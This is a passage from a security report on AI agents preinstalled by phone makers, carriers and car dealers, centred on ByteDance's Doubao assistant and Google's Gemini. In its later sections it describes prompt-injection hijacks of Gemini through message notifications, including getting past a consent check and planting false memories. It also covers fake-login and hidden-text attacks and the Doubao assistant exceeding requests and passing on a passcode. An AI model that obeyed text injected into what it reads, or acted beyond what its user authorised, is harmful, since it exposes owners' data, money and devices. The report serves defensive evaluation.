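# AI Agents Preinstalled by Manufacturers, Carriers and Dealers: Security Risks and What to Require

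## What a preinstalled AI agent is and who installs it

A preinstalled AI agent is AI software that comes with a phone, car or household device and can carry out actions for the user as well as answer questions. The manufacturer usually installs it, but sometimes a mobile carrier, car dealer or shop does. An agent is a more serious concern than other bundled software because it can do many of the things the owner can do with the device, so anyone evaluating such a product needs to ask who else could get it to act.

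In September 2026 the Chinese brand Nubia launched the NaviX Ultra. According to TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026), it was the first mass-market phone to ship with the consumer version of the Doubao Phone Assistant, an agent from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The owner gives the agent a task, and it works through other companies' apps to complete it. On the earlier limited-run phone, the agent could see the whole screen and tap or click as if it were the user, according to Sacks's *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (2026).

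The car example is KARR, an alarm that dealers in Southern California have installed under dashboards since 2017. It links by Bluetooth to a phone app that can lock and unlock the doors and keep a parked car from starting. Dealers offer it as a paid extra, but UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* reports that it stays active in the cars of buyers who decline it. The university's researchers found a flaw that exposed at least 2.2 million cars to strangers as far as five yards away. KARR has no AI, but as with the phone, someone earlier in the supply chain installed something that can act and left it on.

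### Assistants, agents and the ways in

An AI assistant answers a request, while an agent carries it out. In an example from Sacks, an assistant asked for a weekend of good theatre and cheap food in Beijing would produce an itinerary, while an agent would book the tables, buy the tickets and deliver the receipts. According to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access*, the agent phones that China's government began to approve for network access in August 2026 differ from phones with AI features in the same way. The agent interprets a request, uses system functions and third-party apps, and performs a series of actions by itself. Five models had approval by the end of September.

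A product's name is a poor guide to whether it is an agent. Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi began as voice assistants, but *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts both as agents. A better test is whether the software can change something (send a message, spend money, unlock a door) without the user performing that step. An over-the-air update (a software change a company sends over a network, with no workshop visit) can turn an assistant into an agent after the sale. Its mistakes then have more serious consequences. Nubia puts the NaviX Ultra's end-to-end success rate above 80%, according to 凤凰网's *努比亚NaviX Ultra发布* (2026), so nearly one task in five could still go wrong.

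What an agent can do depends on its permissions. A phone's operating system reserves some permissions, called system privileges, for software that the device maker installed or signed. The agent on the first Doubao phone had one, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. An ordinary app from a store would not normally get it, even with the owner's consent.

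A remote command path is any route by which someone outside the device can make it act. KARR has a short-range radio link. Many cars also have a longer-range path through telematics, the equipment that links a vehicle to a phone app or a company's servers for tracking and remote commands. An AI agent adds a path that older equipment lacks, because it processes material from other people, such as web pages, messages, shop listings and pictures. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in the text or images an AI system reads, and the system follows them instead of treating them as content. The attacker doesn't need a password or a radio, only a way to place text or images where the agent will read them.

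### Why each seller puts it there

An intermediary is a manufacturer, carrier, dealer or retailer that puts software or hardware into a device before the buyer gets it. Intermediaries do this for quite different reasons, which matter when writing rules for them, because a rule that costs a phone maker nothing may remove a dealer's whole profit on the item.

Phone makers preinstall agents partly because agents work better that way. An agent that moves between apps needs access to the screen, personal data and the device's functions, and the company that controls the operating system is best placed to grant it. In South Korea's Electronic Times, 김 (2026), in *AI 스마트폰 경쟁, 이제는 '모델' 아닌 '권한' 싸움*, reported an industry view that system permissions, connected services and user trust will matter more than model quality in deciding the market for AI phones. Makers also need something new to sell, as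 smartphone shipments in China fell 4.2% in the first half of 2026, to about 134 million. Oppo, Vivo and Honor all presented operating systems rebuilt around agents in one week of September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese phone makers integrate agentic AI into new models* (2026).

Another company can also pay a manufacturer to preinstall its agent. In April 2025 a Google executive testified in a US antitrust case that Google pays Samsung to preinstall its Gemini AI app. Nylen's *Google paid Samsung ‘enormous sums’ for Gemini AI app installs* reports that the contract runs for at least two years and gives Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each device plus a percentage of what Google earns from subscriptions and advertisements in the app. By then, courts had twice found that Google's practice of paying for installations broke the law. ByteDance planned to license its agent to other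 Chinese phone makers, Scientific American reported. The company that runs the agent may therefore not be the one whose name is on the phone, which matters when something needs fixing.

The evidence on carriers is thinner and concerns ordinary apps. Digital Turbine (2026), a company that places apps on new phones, reported revenue of $565.3 million for the year to March 2026 and a "revenue share" cost of $243.6 million, about 43% of that revenue. It does not name the recipients, but it lists as a business risk that a significant part of its revenue comes from a limited number of wireless carriers and customers, so carriers probably receive a good part of the money. Sholtz writes in *5 Android Phone Apps You Can Safely Uninstall* (2026) that makers and carriers load Android phones with apps that serve their own interests first. An agent that decides where its user shops or books a table should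 be worth more to its developer than an icon on the home screen, so developers will probably make similar payments to have agents preinstalled. Carriers may also want to do more than distribute agents for payment. In China, the state-owned telecoms companies are competing with the internet platforms to set the technical standards for agents.

Dealers first install trackers to manage their stock, because cars move constantly between lots, body shops and test drives, and some are stolen. Canadian Auto Dealer's *Managing dealership inventory and mitigating theft* describes a tracker that the Canadian dealers' association recommends to its members for controlling the lot, recovering stolen cars and earning extra profit. The tracker is easy to sell because it is already in the car when the customer signs. Solera, which sells trackers to dealers who also lend to their customers, advertises that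 they reduce missed payments and speed up recoveries. These dealers want to follow the car after the sale because they are the owner's creditors.

The Canadian scheme also shows that a dealer can do all this without leaving live equipment behind. Its wireless tracker doesn't connect to the car's wiring, and a dealer can remove and reuse it if the customer declines. Removing a KARR unit requires opening the dashboard, then cutting and reconnecting wires that run into the ignition system.

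### How the buyer's position differs

Someone who installs an app chooses it, could have picked a rival, probably saw a request for permissions, and can delete it. The buyer of a device with a preinstalled agent gets none of these choices, and may not know there was anything to decide. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) warns that owners may be unaware of an active dealer-fitted system in their own car. Aaron Schulman, who led that research, estimates that about half the owners of cars with the KARR anti-theft system do not know they have it (KPBS, *UCSD researchers discover flaw in KARR anti-theft system*, 2026).

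Resale makes the problem worse. Several hundred thousand of the vulnerable cars have left Southern California as used cars, some for Canada and a few for places as far away as Japan, and their current owners weren't there when a dealer offered the alarm.

Phone buyers normally know that the agent exists, since the maker advertises it, but they have no way to check what it can do. Android Central's opinion piece *Interactive AI should be more optional. Instead, it's being forced on us* complains that owners must blindly trust companies that hope to make a lot of money from them. It argues that software should have more power over a phone than its owner does only if the owner asked for that. The writer admits to distrusting the whole industry, but owners still can't check the agent for themselves.

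### The case for building the agent in

Makers have a serious argument that preinstalling an agent may be better than leaving the choice to users, who may install a very bad one. One company can vet, support and update a built-in agent, and can be blamed if it fails.

Forrester's *The EU's Digital Markets Act Meets The Mobile OS, Round Two* makes this argument against European regulators, who want to use the EU's competition law for very large platforms to make Apple and Google give outside assistants the same access as their own. Malware has got into both companies' official app stores. It rarely reaches the core of the operating system, but a malicious assistant would not need to, because it would already have free access to the owner's apps, settings and account data. Businesses are also poorly placed to notice. In Forrester's 2026 security survey, only about 40% of environments used mobile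 antivirus software and 35% used mobile threat defence, which watches phones for signs of attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested five open-source agents that users set up themselves, running on a computer connected to the phone. Every one was vulnerable to at least six of the team's seven attacks. This was partly because the agents had no proper interface to the phone and relied on channels meant for debugging or accessibility, whereas an agent from the device maker can use protected ones. The team also sometimes had trouble reporting the flaws because several of the agents were research projects. KARR has other problems, but its manufacturer met with researchers and eventually issued a fix.

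This is good evidence against careless self-installation. It is much weaker evidence that built-in agents are safe, because the team did not test any. DoNews' *全球首款AI智能体手机正式上市！努比亚NaviX Ultra 5499元起* relays Nubia's assurances that the button that wakes the agent checks the user's fingerprint and that the agent acts only within the user's authorization, but these are a seller's claims at a product launch. Central supply also means that one mistake can affect many devices. All KARR units relied on the same key, so cracking it once gave researchers access to every car with a unit installed.

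The larger gap in the makers' case is that it covers the agent's quality but not the user's consent. A company can vet an agent thoroughly and still ship it switched off, then ask the user before turning it on.

### Why cars are the best comparison

Agent phones went on general sale only in September 2026, too recently to have much of an incident record, but cars have a long one. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Bianchi, Brighente and colleagues, recounts how thieves have targeted remote entry systems ever since carmakers introduced them. By the summer of 2015 researchers had hijacked a Jeep over the internet, and UW CSE (2015) reported a second way to reach a car's critical driving functions, through the plug-in devices that insurers give drivers to monitor mileage and speed. So for more than a decade, outside companies have been adding connected devices, for their own purposes,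 to cars that other people drive.

Since the early 2020s, carmakers in Europe and several other markets have had to meet cybersecurity rules to get type approval, the certification a vehicle model needs before it can be sold. Regulators of phones and household devices can see which problems these rules have caught or missed.

The comparison with cars is of little use for understanding prompt injection, because a car alarm responds only to a short list of fixed commands and doesn't process web pages. It is much more useful for understanding hidden equipment, slow repairs and failures to inform owners.

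### What to require, and what "kill switch" means

Those problems suggest three requirements. Consent means that the owner agrees to the agent, knowing what it may do, before it can act. Patching means that an identifiable company repairs flaws for as long as people use the device, and that the repairs reach the device. (The KARR fix requires the owner to download an app, so an owner who has never heard of KARR may never get it.) An off switch lets the owner change their mind. Each requirement covers a weakness in the others, since owners can't consent to a flaw that is discovered later, and even a fully patched agent is no use to someone who never wanted it.

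The off switch needs the most careful wording, because people use "kill switch" for three devices that put power in different hands.

An owner's off switch stops the agent from both acting and receiving commands. A setting that hides the agent's icon while the software still receives commands from a server is not an off switch.

A provider's stop lets the company behind an agent halt it on all devices at once, which is useful when a serious flaw becomes public. ByteDance did something similar but more limited in December 2025, when it restricted what its phone agent could do in finance, rewards and gaming (Singapore Polytechnic, *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall*, 2025). The device's owner has no say in a provider's stop, and a company that can switch functions off remotely may also be able to switch them back on.

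A remote immobiliser lets someone at a distance stop the whole device from working, for example by keeping a car from starting. Dealers and lenders may have honest uses for one, but a stranger who gains control of it can use it to disable the device, as KARR's owners learned. A manufacturer could satisfy a rule that only requires a "kill switch" by fitting a remote immobiliser, which would add a remote command path when the rule was meant to close one.

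## Finding out what is installed, what it may do and whether it can be removed

A reviewer can't apply these requirements to software they don't know is there, so the first step is an inventory. For each preinstalled agent, it should record who installed it, who runs it, what it can read, what it can do, which servers control it, and what happens when the owner tries to remove it. Advertising normally covers what the agent can do, because that sells the phone, but the other entries take more research.

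The installer and the operator need separate entries because each can pass a complaint on to the other. The entry for what the agent can read should cover everything that may appear on the screen while it works, including an incoming message from a friend. Servers matter because they receive the owner's data and can send back instructions, which makes each one a remote command path.

The best starting point is the device's own list of packages, the units in which Android installs software. Bayton, a public database of software preinstalled on Android devices, records each package's name, the company whose key signed it and the number of permissions it requests. Its list for one Oukitel device includes an app called AI Beacon, with no signer recorded. The app may be harmless, but a reviewer would have to ask Oukitel who wrote it and what it does.

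### How Android ranks software

Every Android app carries a digital signature made with its developer's secret key. Android gives each permission a protection level, and the Android Developers documentation names the main levels as normal, dangerous and signature. The phone grants normal permissions, such as internet access, without asking the user, but asks before granting dangerous ones, such as reading contacts or using the microphone. It grants signature permissions only to software signed with the same key as the software that defined the permission. For permissions that belong to the operating system, that is usually the phone maker's key.

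An ordinary app from a store can get normal and dangerous permissions, and the owner can delete it. A system app sits in the system image, the protected part of the phone's storage that holds the operating system. The owner can't delete it from there, and the maker may give it some privileged permissions that store apps can't have. Android treats software signed with the maker's system key as part of the operating system and gives it the signature permissions it requests.

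The inventory should record both whether each preinstalled app can be removed and what it can access, because one does not determine the other. A preinstalled game may be impossible to delete and still have no more access than a downloaded one.

The largest version of the Google app that Bayton has recorded requests 161 permissions. The user decides on 24 of them, the phone grants 37 at installation, and Android reserves 39 for system software. The remaining 61 are vendor-specific or missing from the public catalogue, so more than a third of the list can't be judged from Android's documentation alone. The app requests permission to read and send text messages, place calls and start itself when the phone starts. Two of the permissions it requests are clearly relevant to agents. EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS is an internal permission that only the system can grant, and ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL has no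 description. A particular phone may not grant every permission the app requests, so the reviewer should check the device itself.

An agent can also read the screen and press buttons without any system privilege by using Android's accessibility services, which exist to help people with disabilities use their phones. Sacks describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, of six phones with AI agents. The agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying users, and could then see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some of the phones turned the permissions off again after the task, but others left them on after hailing a ride. A reviewer can repeat this test in a few minutes by checking the accessibility settings before and after giving the agent a task.

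### Uninstalling, disabling and hiding

A seller who calls an agent "removable" may mean that the owner can uninstall it, disable it or hide it. According to Google's consumer guide to Android, uninstalling deletes an app and its data. Disabling takes the app off the home screen and stops it from running or updating, but it stays on the phone and the owner can turn it back on. Hiding an app removes only its icon.

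A disabled app gets no updates, so an owner who turns it back on a year later may be running a version with known flaws until the update arrives.

Uninstalling a system app may not delete it from the phone. Many phones, for example, hold two copies of the Google app, the original in the system image and a newer one installed over it. An administrator can remove the app for a user, but the original stays in the system image, and the app can be restored from it. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the agent comes back after a factory reset or a system update, and test both.

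AICore, for example, has a misleading name. It is the Android component that runs AI models on the phone itself for other apps to use. Google's guide describes it as essential for basic phone functions. PhoneArena's *I disabled AI Core on my Android and instantly regretted it* reports that the phone still worked with AICore turned off, though the camera took longer to process some photos. The article warns of trouble with live captions, voice typing and text suggestions, and recommends leaving AICore alone. It took up 6.7 GB on one of the writer's phones and 149 MB on another he had just set up.

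More important for a reviewer, the Gemini assistant kept working normally after AICore was disabled. This is one person's experience with a few phones, but it suggests that a fleet manager who disables AICore to remove Google's agent would lose some useful features and still have the agent. The only safe way to check is to disable the component and then ask the agent to do something.

### The Doubao dispute of December 2025

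The Nubia M153, which ByteDance and the Chinese manufacturer ZTE launched on 1 December 2025, is the best-documented case of an agent with system privileges. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was aimed at developers and people in the industry. According to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025), ByteDance's Doubao team started the project, and ZTE mainly did the manufacturing. ByteDance had approached other phone makers, but most declined to give an outside company such deep access. ZTE had more reason to agree, since its share of the smartphone market had fallen to 1.5% by 2019.

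ZTE gave the assistant a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software feed taps, swipes and key presses into the phone as if the user had made them. According to Ma (2025), in the opinion piece *What If ByteDance's Doubao AI Smartphone Belonged to Tencent?*, ZTE granted it by signing the assistant with its own system key. The permission covers only input, although press reports often said it also allowed screen reading. An agent needs separate access to see what it is tapping, so a reviewer should look for both.

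Problems began within two days. Lv, Li and Zheng, in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, reported that WeChat, the messaging and payment app that most people in China depend on, was logging users out when the assistant tried to operate it, with a message citing an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to turn the assistant off before continuing. Some users found their accounts frozen on other apps, according to China Daily (2025), and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payment affiliate Alipay also blocked the phone. WeChat denied taking any specific action and suggested that users had triggered its existing security controls.

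The banks couldn't tell the agent's taps from the customer's. A manager at a city bank in eastern China later told a reporter for 中新经纬's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026) that the bank also worried about the safety of customers' money, about leaks and about who would be liable for a loss. Software that captures the screen to find a button also picks up notifications and private chats. A mistaken bank transfer is hard to reverse, unlike mistakes that can be corrected by trying again.

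Some observers thought the dispute was really about competition. ByteDance and WeChat's owner, Tencent, are old rivals, and an agent that works through other companies' apps threatens the advertising and traffic those apps depend on. Tencent had made a similar objection in 2017, when it reported Huawei to regulators over an Honor phone that suggested restaurants based on users' WeChat conversations. Rivalry probably explains part of WeChat's reaction, but it explains much less of the banks', since state-owned banks have little to lose from ByteDance's success in shopping or video.

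ByteDance replied that there had been no hacking. The Doubao team acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS was a system-level permission but said the assistant could use it only after the user had authorized it. It added that the assistant would not handle payments or identity checks, and would not store screen content in the cloud for training. Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's video app Douyin, argued that an owner authorizing an assistant has nothing to do with intrusion or invasion of privacy, as 心月 (2025) reported for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. He also said that the company's white paper disclosed how the assistant used its permissions, and that the preview was not aimed at ordinary consumers.

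The reply is fair in that users did turn the feature on, and nobody showed that the assistant had acted without them. But users agreed only to the feature, and ZTE had granted the permission before the phone was sold. The white paper's passage on operating the phone describes confirmations for risky actions without naming INJECT_EVENTS, so a user who read it would learn what the assistant did but not how much power it had. The companies whose apps the assistant operated had not agreed to anything.

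The promise about screen content also covered less than it seemed to, because a company can upload a screenshot without keeping it for training. Sacks describes a viral video, since removed, in which a user's bank balance appeared on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. Nobody has publicly established why. The security company DARKNAVY later examined the phone and found that the agent sometimes sends compressed screenshots to a cloud server for analysis, according to Positive Technologies' *AI‑powered smartphone* (2026).

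ByteDance then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, and on 5 December it announced the restrictions on finance, rewards and gaming. PANews' *Doubao Mobile issued a statement regarding adjustments* (2025) described the financial restriction as a temporary suspension. But according to 中国宁波网's *豆包手机助手：主动对银行、支付等金融类应用限制相关的操作能力* (2026), the assistant was still restricted in banking, payments, lending and similar services in October 2026, and by then 155 apps had also refused it under an opt-out protocol that ByteDance had since introduced.

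ByteDance restricted the assistant's functions, but none of the announced changes removed the INJECT_EVENTS permission, so what the assistant was able to do did not change. An inventory should therefore list permissions separately from functions. It should also be dated, because the M153's functions changed four days after it went on sale.

### What is on sale now

ByteDance released the consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, with phone control only as a beta feature. The feature works through simulated taps and through tools that apps support (Ma, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, 2026). When a user asks for a car to the office, the assistant confirms the usual address, picks a type of vehicle and starts the order. It can also answer questions about whatever is on the screen and search the phone's photos, messages and notes (TechNode, *Doubao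 Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls*, 2026). The assistant acts more cautiously in this version, but it can still read a lot of personal data.

By the end of September, China's industry ministry had approved five agent phones: Nubia's NaviX Ultra, three models in Honor's Magic 9 series, and the STEPX Neo, from a subsidiary of the AI developer StepFun. They would need quite different inventories. ByteDance supplies the agent on the Nubia phone but doesn't make the phone, while the STEPX Neo comes from a company that develops both. Honor built its agent framework into its own version of Android, so it appears to be both installer and operator. But in late 2025 Honor was using StepFun's models, so a reviewer should still ask whose model receives the data. Yicai Global's report on the approvals mentions no separate security test of the agents, and a buyer shouldn't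 treat permission to connect to a network as evidence that an agent is safe.

Outside China, the most important agent is Google's. In May 2026 Google announced Gemini Intelligence, a set of Android 17 functions that can work through a user's apps. In one demonstration, a user could ask it to find a course's textbooks and put them in a shopping cart, which might involve looking at a photo, searching Gmail and opening a shop. It may also be able to make payments. Google planned to release it first on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and its own Pixel 10, as early as that summer. Kashif (2026), in *Gemini Wants To Take Over Your Android Phone*, wrote before the release that most of the functions would be opt-in, but that removing part of the operating system would probably be harder than deleting an app. An owner who never opts in still has the software on the phone, and a later update could change the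 default.

In-car assistants have mostly had narrower powers. When Volkswagen announced in January 2024 that it would add ChatGPT to its IDA voice assistant, it said that IDA could control the infotainment system, navigation and air conditioning, and that ChatGPT would have no access to vehicle data. Tesla put the chatbot Grok in its cars in July 2025 and told owners that it could not issue commands to the car. By the end of that year, a software update let Grok set and change navigation destinations, so it can change where a Tesla goes when the car is steering itself along the route. A fleet buyer needs a list of the functions the assistant can control in the current software version, and should ask the carmaker for a new list after each update.

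### The demonstration app on Pixel phones

The preinstalled software that matters most may be unadvertised. In August 2024 the mobile security company iVerify reported that a very large share of the Pixel phones Google had shipped since September 2017 contained an app called Showcase. The software company Smith Micro wrote it for the American carrier Verizon, to put phones in its shops into a demonstration mode. The app was also on phones that had never been in a Verizon shop. It had system privileges, and owners could not uninstall it in the normal way. iVerify warned that an attacker might use it to take over a phone.

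The app was off by default. Google said an attacker would need the phone itself and the user's password to exploit it, and that it had seen no sign of anyone doing so. Verizon was no longer using the app. Google promised to remove it from all supported Pixel phones through a software update, and said the new Pixel 9 did not have it.

A shop's demonstration tool stayed on customers' phones for about seven years, though the danger was probably smaller than the first headlines suggested. The app wasn't an agent, but a carrier could leave an agent on phones in the same way. An inventory should therefore include software that is switched off and record who asked for it.

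### A completed inventory: the Nubia M153

Much of what outsiders know about the M153's design comes from ByteDance's white paper, which is a seller's account. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025) translates it into English and adds comments, which deserve less weight than ByteDance's text because Phala has a commercial interest in the security technology described.

According to the white paper, some AI models run on the phone, including ones that read text in images and interpret pictures and video. Other work goes to ByteDance's cloud. Risky actions in six categories need a second confirmation from the user: permissions and privacy, financial transactions, device control, legal matters, irreversible actions and health data. Global Memory records what the user does to help with later replies. The owner can turn it off, delete its records, and limit it by app, time or place.

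In the table, "not disclosed" means that neither the white paper's chapters on the agent and its cloud nor the news coverage answers the question.

| Entry | What is public | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Who installed it | ZTE, which makes the phone and gave the assistant system privileges | What ZTE and ByteDance agreed about those privileges, and who can withdraw them |
| Who runs it | ByteDance | Which company pays if the agent causes a loss |
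| Level | Maker-signed software with INJECT_EVENTS | A full list of its permissions |
| What it can read | The screen, local images and text, and activity in the apps that the owner lets Global Memory record | Whether it filters out other people's messages that appear during a task |
| What it can do | Tap, swipe and type in other apps, with a second confirmation for risky actions. ByteDance has withdrawn or restricted WeChat, finance, reward collection and some games | How it recognises a risky action, and how often it misses one |
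| Which servers it answers to | ByteDance's cloud, over encrypted connections. Positive Technologies reports that some screenshots go to a cloud server | Which tasks send screenshots, and which countries the servers are in |
| What the owner can turn off | Global Memory, at any time. The assistant's features need consent before they start | Whether turning the assistant off also stops it from receiving commands |
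| Whether the owner can remove it | No public answer. Software at this level normally stays in the system image | Whether the owner can uninstall or disable it, and whether a reset brings it back |
| How it changes after sale | ByteDance announced new limits on its functions four days after launch | How long ZTE and ByteDance will supply security fixes |

A reviewer with the phone could fill some of these gaps in an afternoon by reading the package's permissions, trying to disable it and checking whether it still contacts a server. Only ZTE and ByteDance can answer questions about the contract, liability and length of support. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (2026), a security analysis that takes the Doubao assistant as its main case, shows that researchers can study such an agent from outside, but buyers should not have to commission research to learn whether they can remove the agent.

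## How an outsider could take control of a preinstalled agent

Once an inventory has recorded what an agent can do, the reviewer has to work out who else could make it do those things. The five routes to check are content the agent reads, the device's own radio or interface, the provider's servers and accounts, software planted before the sale, and an insider with legitimate access.

Preinstallation makes each of these attacks worse. Every unit of a model carries the same software, so an attack that works on one device will probably work on the rest. The agent may hold system privileges that a downloaded app couldn't get, and an owner who doesn't know the agent is there won't notice when it misbehaves.

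Most of what is known about hijacking phone agents comes from researchers attacking test devices. Malware planted before sale has reached real owners, but its operators made money from advertising and internet traffic, not from AI agents.

### Content the agent reads

Prompt injection is the one route that exists only because the device has an AI agent. An attacker who succeeds doesn't have to break any of the phone's protections, because the agent already has permission to send messages, open apps or unlock a door. The attacker can then do everything the inventory lists under "what it can do".

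Agents are vulnerable because the language model receives the owner's request together with the web page or message the agent is working on, and nothing reliably marks which part is an order. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agents that people install themselves and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way, including IronClaw, which has security as a main design goal. Developers usually add warnings to an agent's standing instructions, but the warnings are also just text, and something the model reads later can override them. The paper concluded that borrowing established operating system techniques, such as keeping each program's memory separate, would address many of the flaws, though some of what these agents do is insecure by design.

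None of those four agents comes preinstalled, but *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* describes the same mixing in ByteDance's Doubao assistant.

### The Gemini flaw disclosed in June 2026

The best-documented hijacking of a preinstalled agent involves Google's Gemini. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (3 June 2026), the security researcher Or Yair showed that an attacker could take control of Gemini's voice assistant by sending a message to someone's phone, without getting any software onto it. On Android, Gemini can read and reply to notifications (The Hacker News, 2026), and apps such as WhatsApp and Slack create notifications from text that other people write.

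Yair could make Gemini give its user false information, such as a fake message from the user's manager. He didn't need to know the names of the victim's contacts, so an attacker could have tried the same thing on very large numbers of people. Few users would have checked, because they tend to ask for their notifications aloud when they can't look at the phone, for instance while driving.

In his demonstrations, he also made Gemini open smart windows in the victim's home and start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. Some of the effects would have lasted. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. This memory is tied to the Google account, so Gemini would also have used a false entry on the user's tablet, computer or smart speaker.

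All of this happened in tests. The user had to be talking to the voice assistant and answer it, and Yair had specially configured the test phone for the Zoom call. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the technique on real people. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* also reports no real-world exploitation, and the "millions" in its headline are potential targets.

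Google has fixed the flaw. SafeBreach reported it on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that it had stopped the attacks by improving its content classifier, a filter that screens what the assistant reads. The flaw became public more than six months later. SafeBreach lists no CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, so a fleet manager who tracks flaws by CVE number would have missed this one. A reviewer should therefore ask the provider for its own list of injection reports and fixes.

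The November fix deserves only moderate confidence, because it closed one attack but probably left similar ones possible. SafeBreach had already hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, an attacker could have used that earlier flaw to delete events, learn the victim's location, control home appliances and steal emails. Google strengthened its defences, but Yair then got around them and achieved almost all the earlier outcomes again, plus the lasting ones. He argues that as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and outside text, an attacker only has to look legitimate. SafeBreach is a security company with an interest in alarming findings, but Google accepted these, and Yair's success against the strengthened defences supports his argument.

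One of the defences Yair got past was a consent check, which let Gemini take a powerful action only if the user appeared to have agreed to it. He could get a "yes" from a user who thought the question was about something else.

### What the July 2026 study measured

In a July 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on five open-source agents, running each attack 20 times per agent to measure how often it worked. They used two ordinary phones, a Google Pixel 4 and a Motorola Moto G100, and assumed that the owner had already installed a malicious app with no special control over the operating system. Three of the attacks changed what the agent saw on the screen, and the other four exploited the channels between the agent and the phone.

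The screen attacks worked against all five agents. When the malicious app displayed a fake WeChat login page, every agent entered the user's credentials in all 20 trials. The team also showed six AI models text too faint for a person to notice, and each model read it in at least 18 of 20 trials. The hidden text was a harmless sentence, so this experiment didn't measure how often an agent would obey an instruction hidden the same way. In a separate case study that combined several attacks, one agent obeyed such an instruction, and the team ran a command on the computer that controlled the phone.

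The study tested only third-party agents, and the team says that agents from phone makers need separate analysis, so applying the results to preinstalled agents is an inference. That inference seems fairly safe for hidden text and fake pages, because those attacks exploit the way models interpret screenshots, and the Doubao assistant also works from screenshots. It is much weaker for the attacks on channels, because most of those depended on debugging tools.

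Zhang and colleagues also doubt the usual safeguard of asking the user to confirm risky actions. If the model decides what counts as risky, an attacker who controls what the model sees can make a payment look routine. They recommend that the type of action trigger the confirmation, regardless of how the model interprets the screen. ByteDance hasn't disclosed which method the Doubao assistant uses.

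### Direct tests of the Doubao assistant

In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zhenhua Zou and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested an agent that ships with the phone, a closer match to the question here. They chose the Doubao assistant for its abilities and deep integration, and they stress that it isn't uniquely insecure.

The permissions they list go well beyond INJECT_EVENTS, which lets the agent tap and type. The component that operates apps could also read the screen, capture protected video and run other apps on a virtual display, out of the owner's sight. The team concluded that an attacker who compromised the agent would effectively control the whole device. The same injection therefore does more damage on an agent with system privileges.

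In the team's experiments, the assistant opened fake copies of WeChat and Gmail instead of the real apps. When the user asked it to check a recent email, it followed a link in the message without checking the address. When the link failed to open, it copied the address into a browser without being asked. When the user asked it to forward the latest message, it passed on a verification code. But it refused to transfer money or delete email, and it couldn't capture screens that apps had marked as protected. These individual cases show that such failures can happen but give little indication of how often.

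The team tested the Doubao assistant in its standard mode and in a Pro mode that reasons for longer, and compared both with Aura, the team's own design. The tests used 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of tests for phone agents. Thirty-five were routine, such as setting an alarm. The other 45 were high-risk tasks that an agent should refuse or handle safely, and ten of those contained injected instructions.

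| System | Routine tasks completed | Harmful instructions carried out | Average time per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, standard | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | about 441 seconds |
| Doubao, Pro | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | about 513 seconds |
| Aura | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | about 69 seconds |

Both Doubao modes resisted all ten injected instructions, so 42% is not the rate at which outsiders can hijack the assistant. Their failures came on tasks that called for judgement about the user's own request or the material involved. In one, the assistant posted a comment endorsing hate speech because the user had asked it to comment. In another, it forwarded a memo with a passcode included, despite an instruction in the memo to leave the passcode out.

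Ten tasks are also too few to be reassuring. An agent that followed one injection in four would still have about a 6% chance of resisting ten in a row. Zou's team suspects that the assistant's defences cover little beyond known attack patterns.

### Aura, a different way to build the agent

In addition to a better filter, Aura divides the agent's power among several agents. One interprets the owner's request and makes a plan, but it can't operate other companies' apps. It passes each step to the relevant app's own agent, which receives only the information that step needs. An agent that books tickets therefore has no access to notifications and can't leak them.

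A protected part of the operating system, called the Agent Kernel, handles everything that passes between the phone's agents. It checks each agent's identity against a registry, screens incoming text, compares each proposed action with what the owner asked for, and keeps a record. If someone has tampered with the kernel, it doesn't load, and the agents stop working until it does.

Aura's measured results are good, but its comparison with the Doubao assistant was uneven. The Doubao assistant is a commercial product that works through ordinary app screens. Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock app interfaces, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash model, so some of its advantage may come from the easier setting or the different model. The results also don't establish that Aura resists injection better, because the Doubao assistant had no failures on the injection tasks. Aura's checks caused one of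 its two failures on routine tasks, when the kernel blocked a harmless action.

Aura also needs app developers to register and supply their own agents, and after the dispute over WeChat and the banking apps it isn't obvious that they would. *AOHP* (2026) describes a less demanding approach, a modified version of Android that works with existing apps and can redact or track sensitive data before an agent gets it. Its results are preliminary, and it depends on accurate descriptions of what each app's functions do and on approval requests that owners can understand and that don't constantly interrupt them.

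Both are research prototypes, but based on them, a reviewer can ask a phone maker whether the part of the agent that reads strangers' messages can also act on them, and if so, what checks apply before it does.

### The device's own radio or interface

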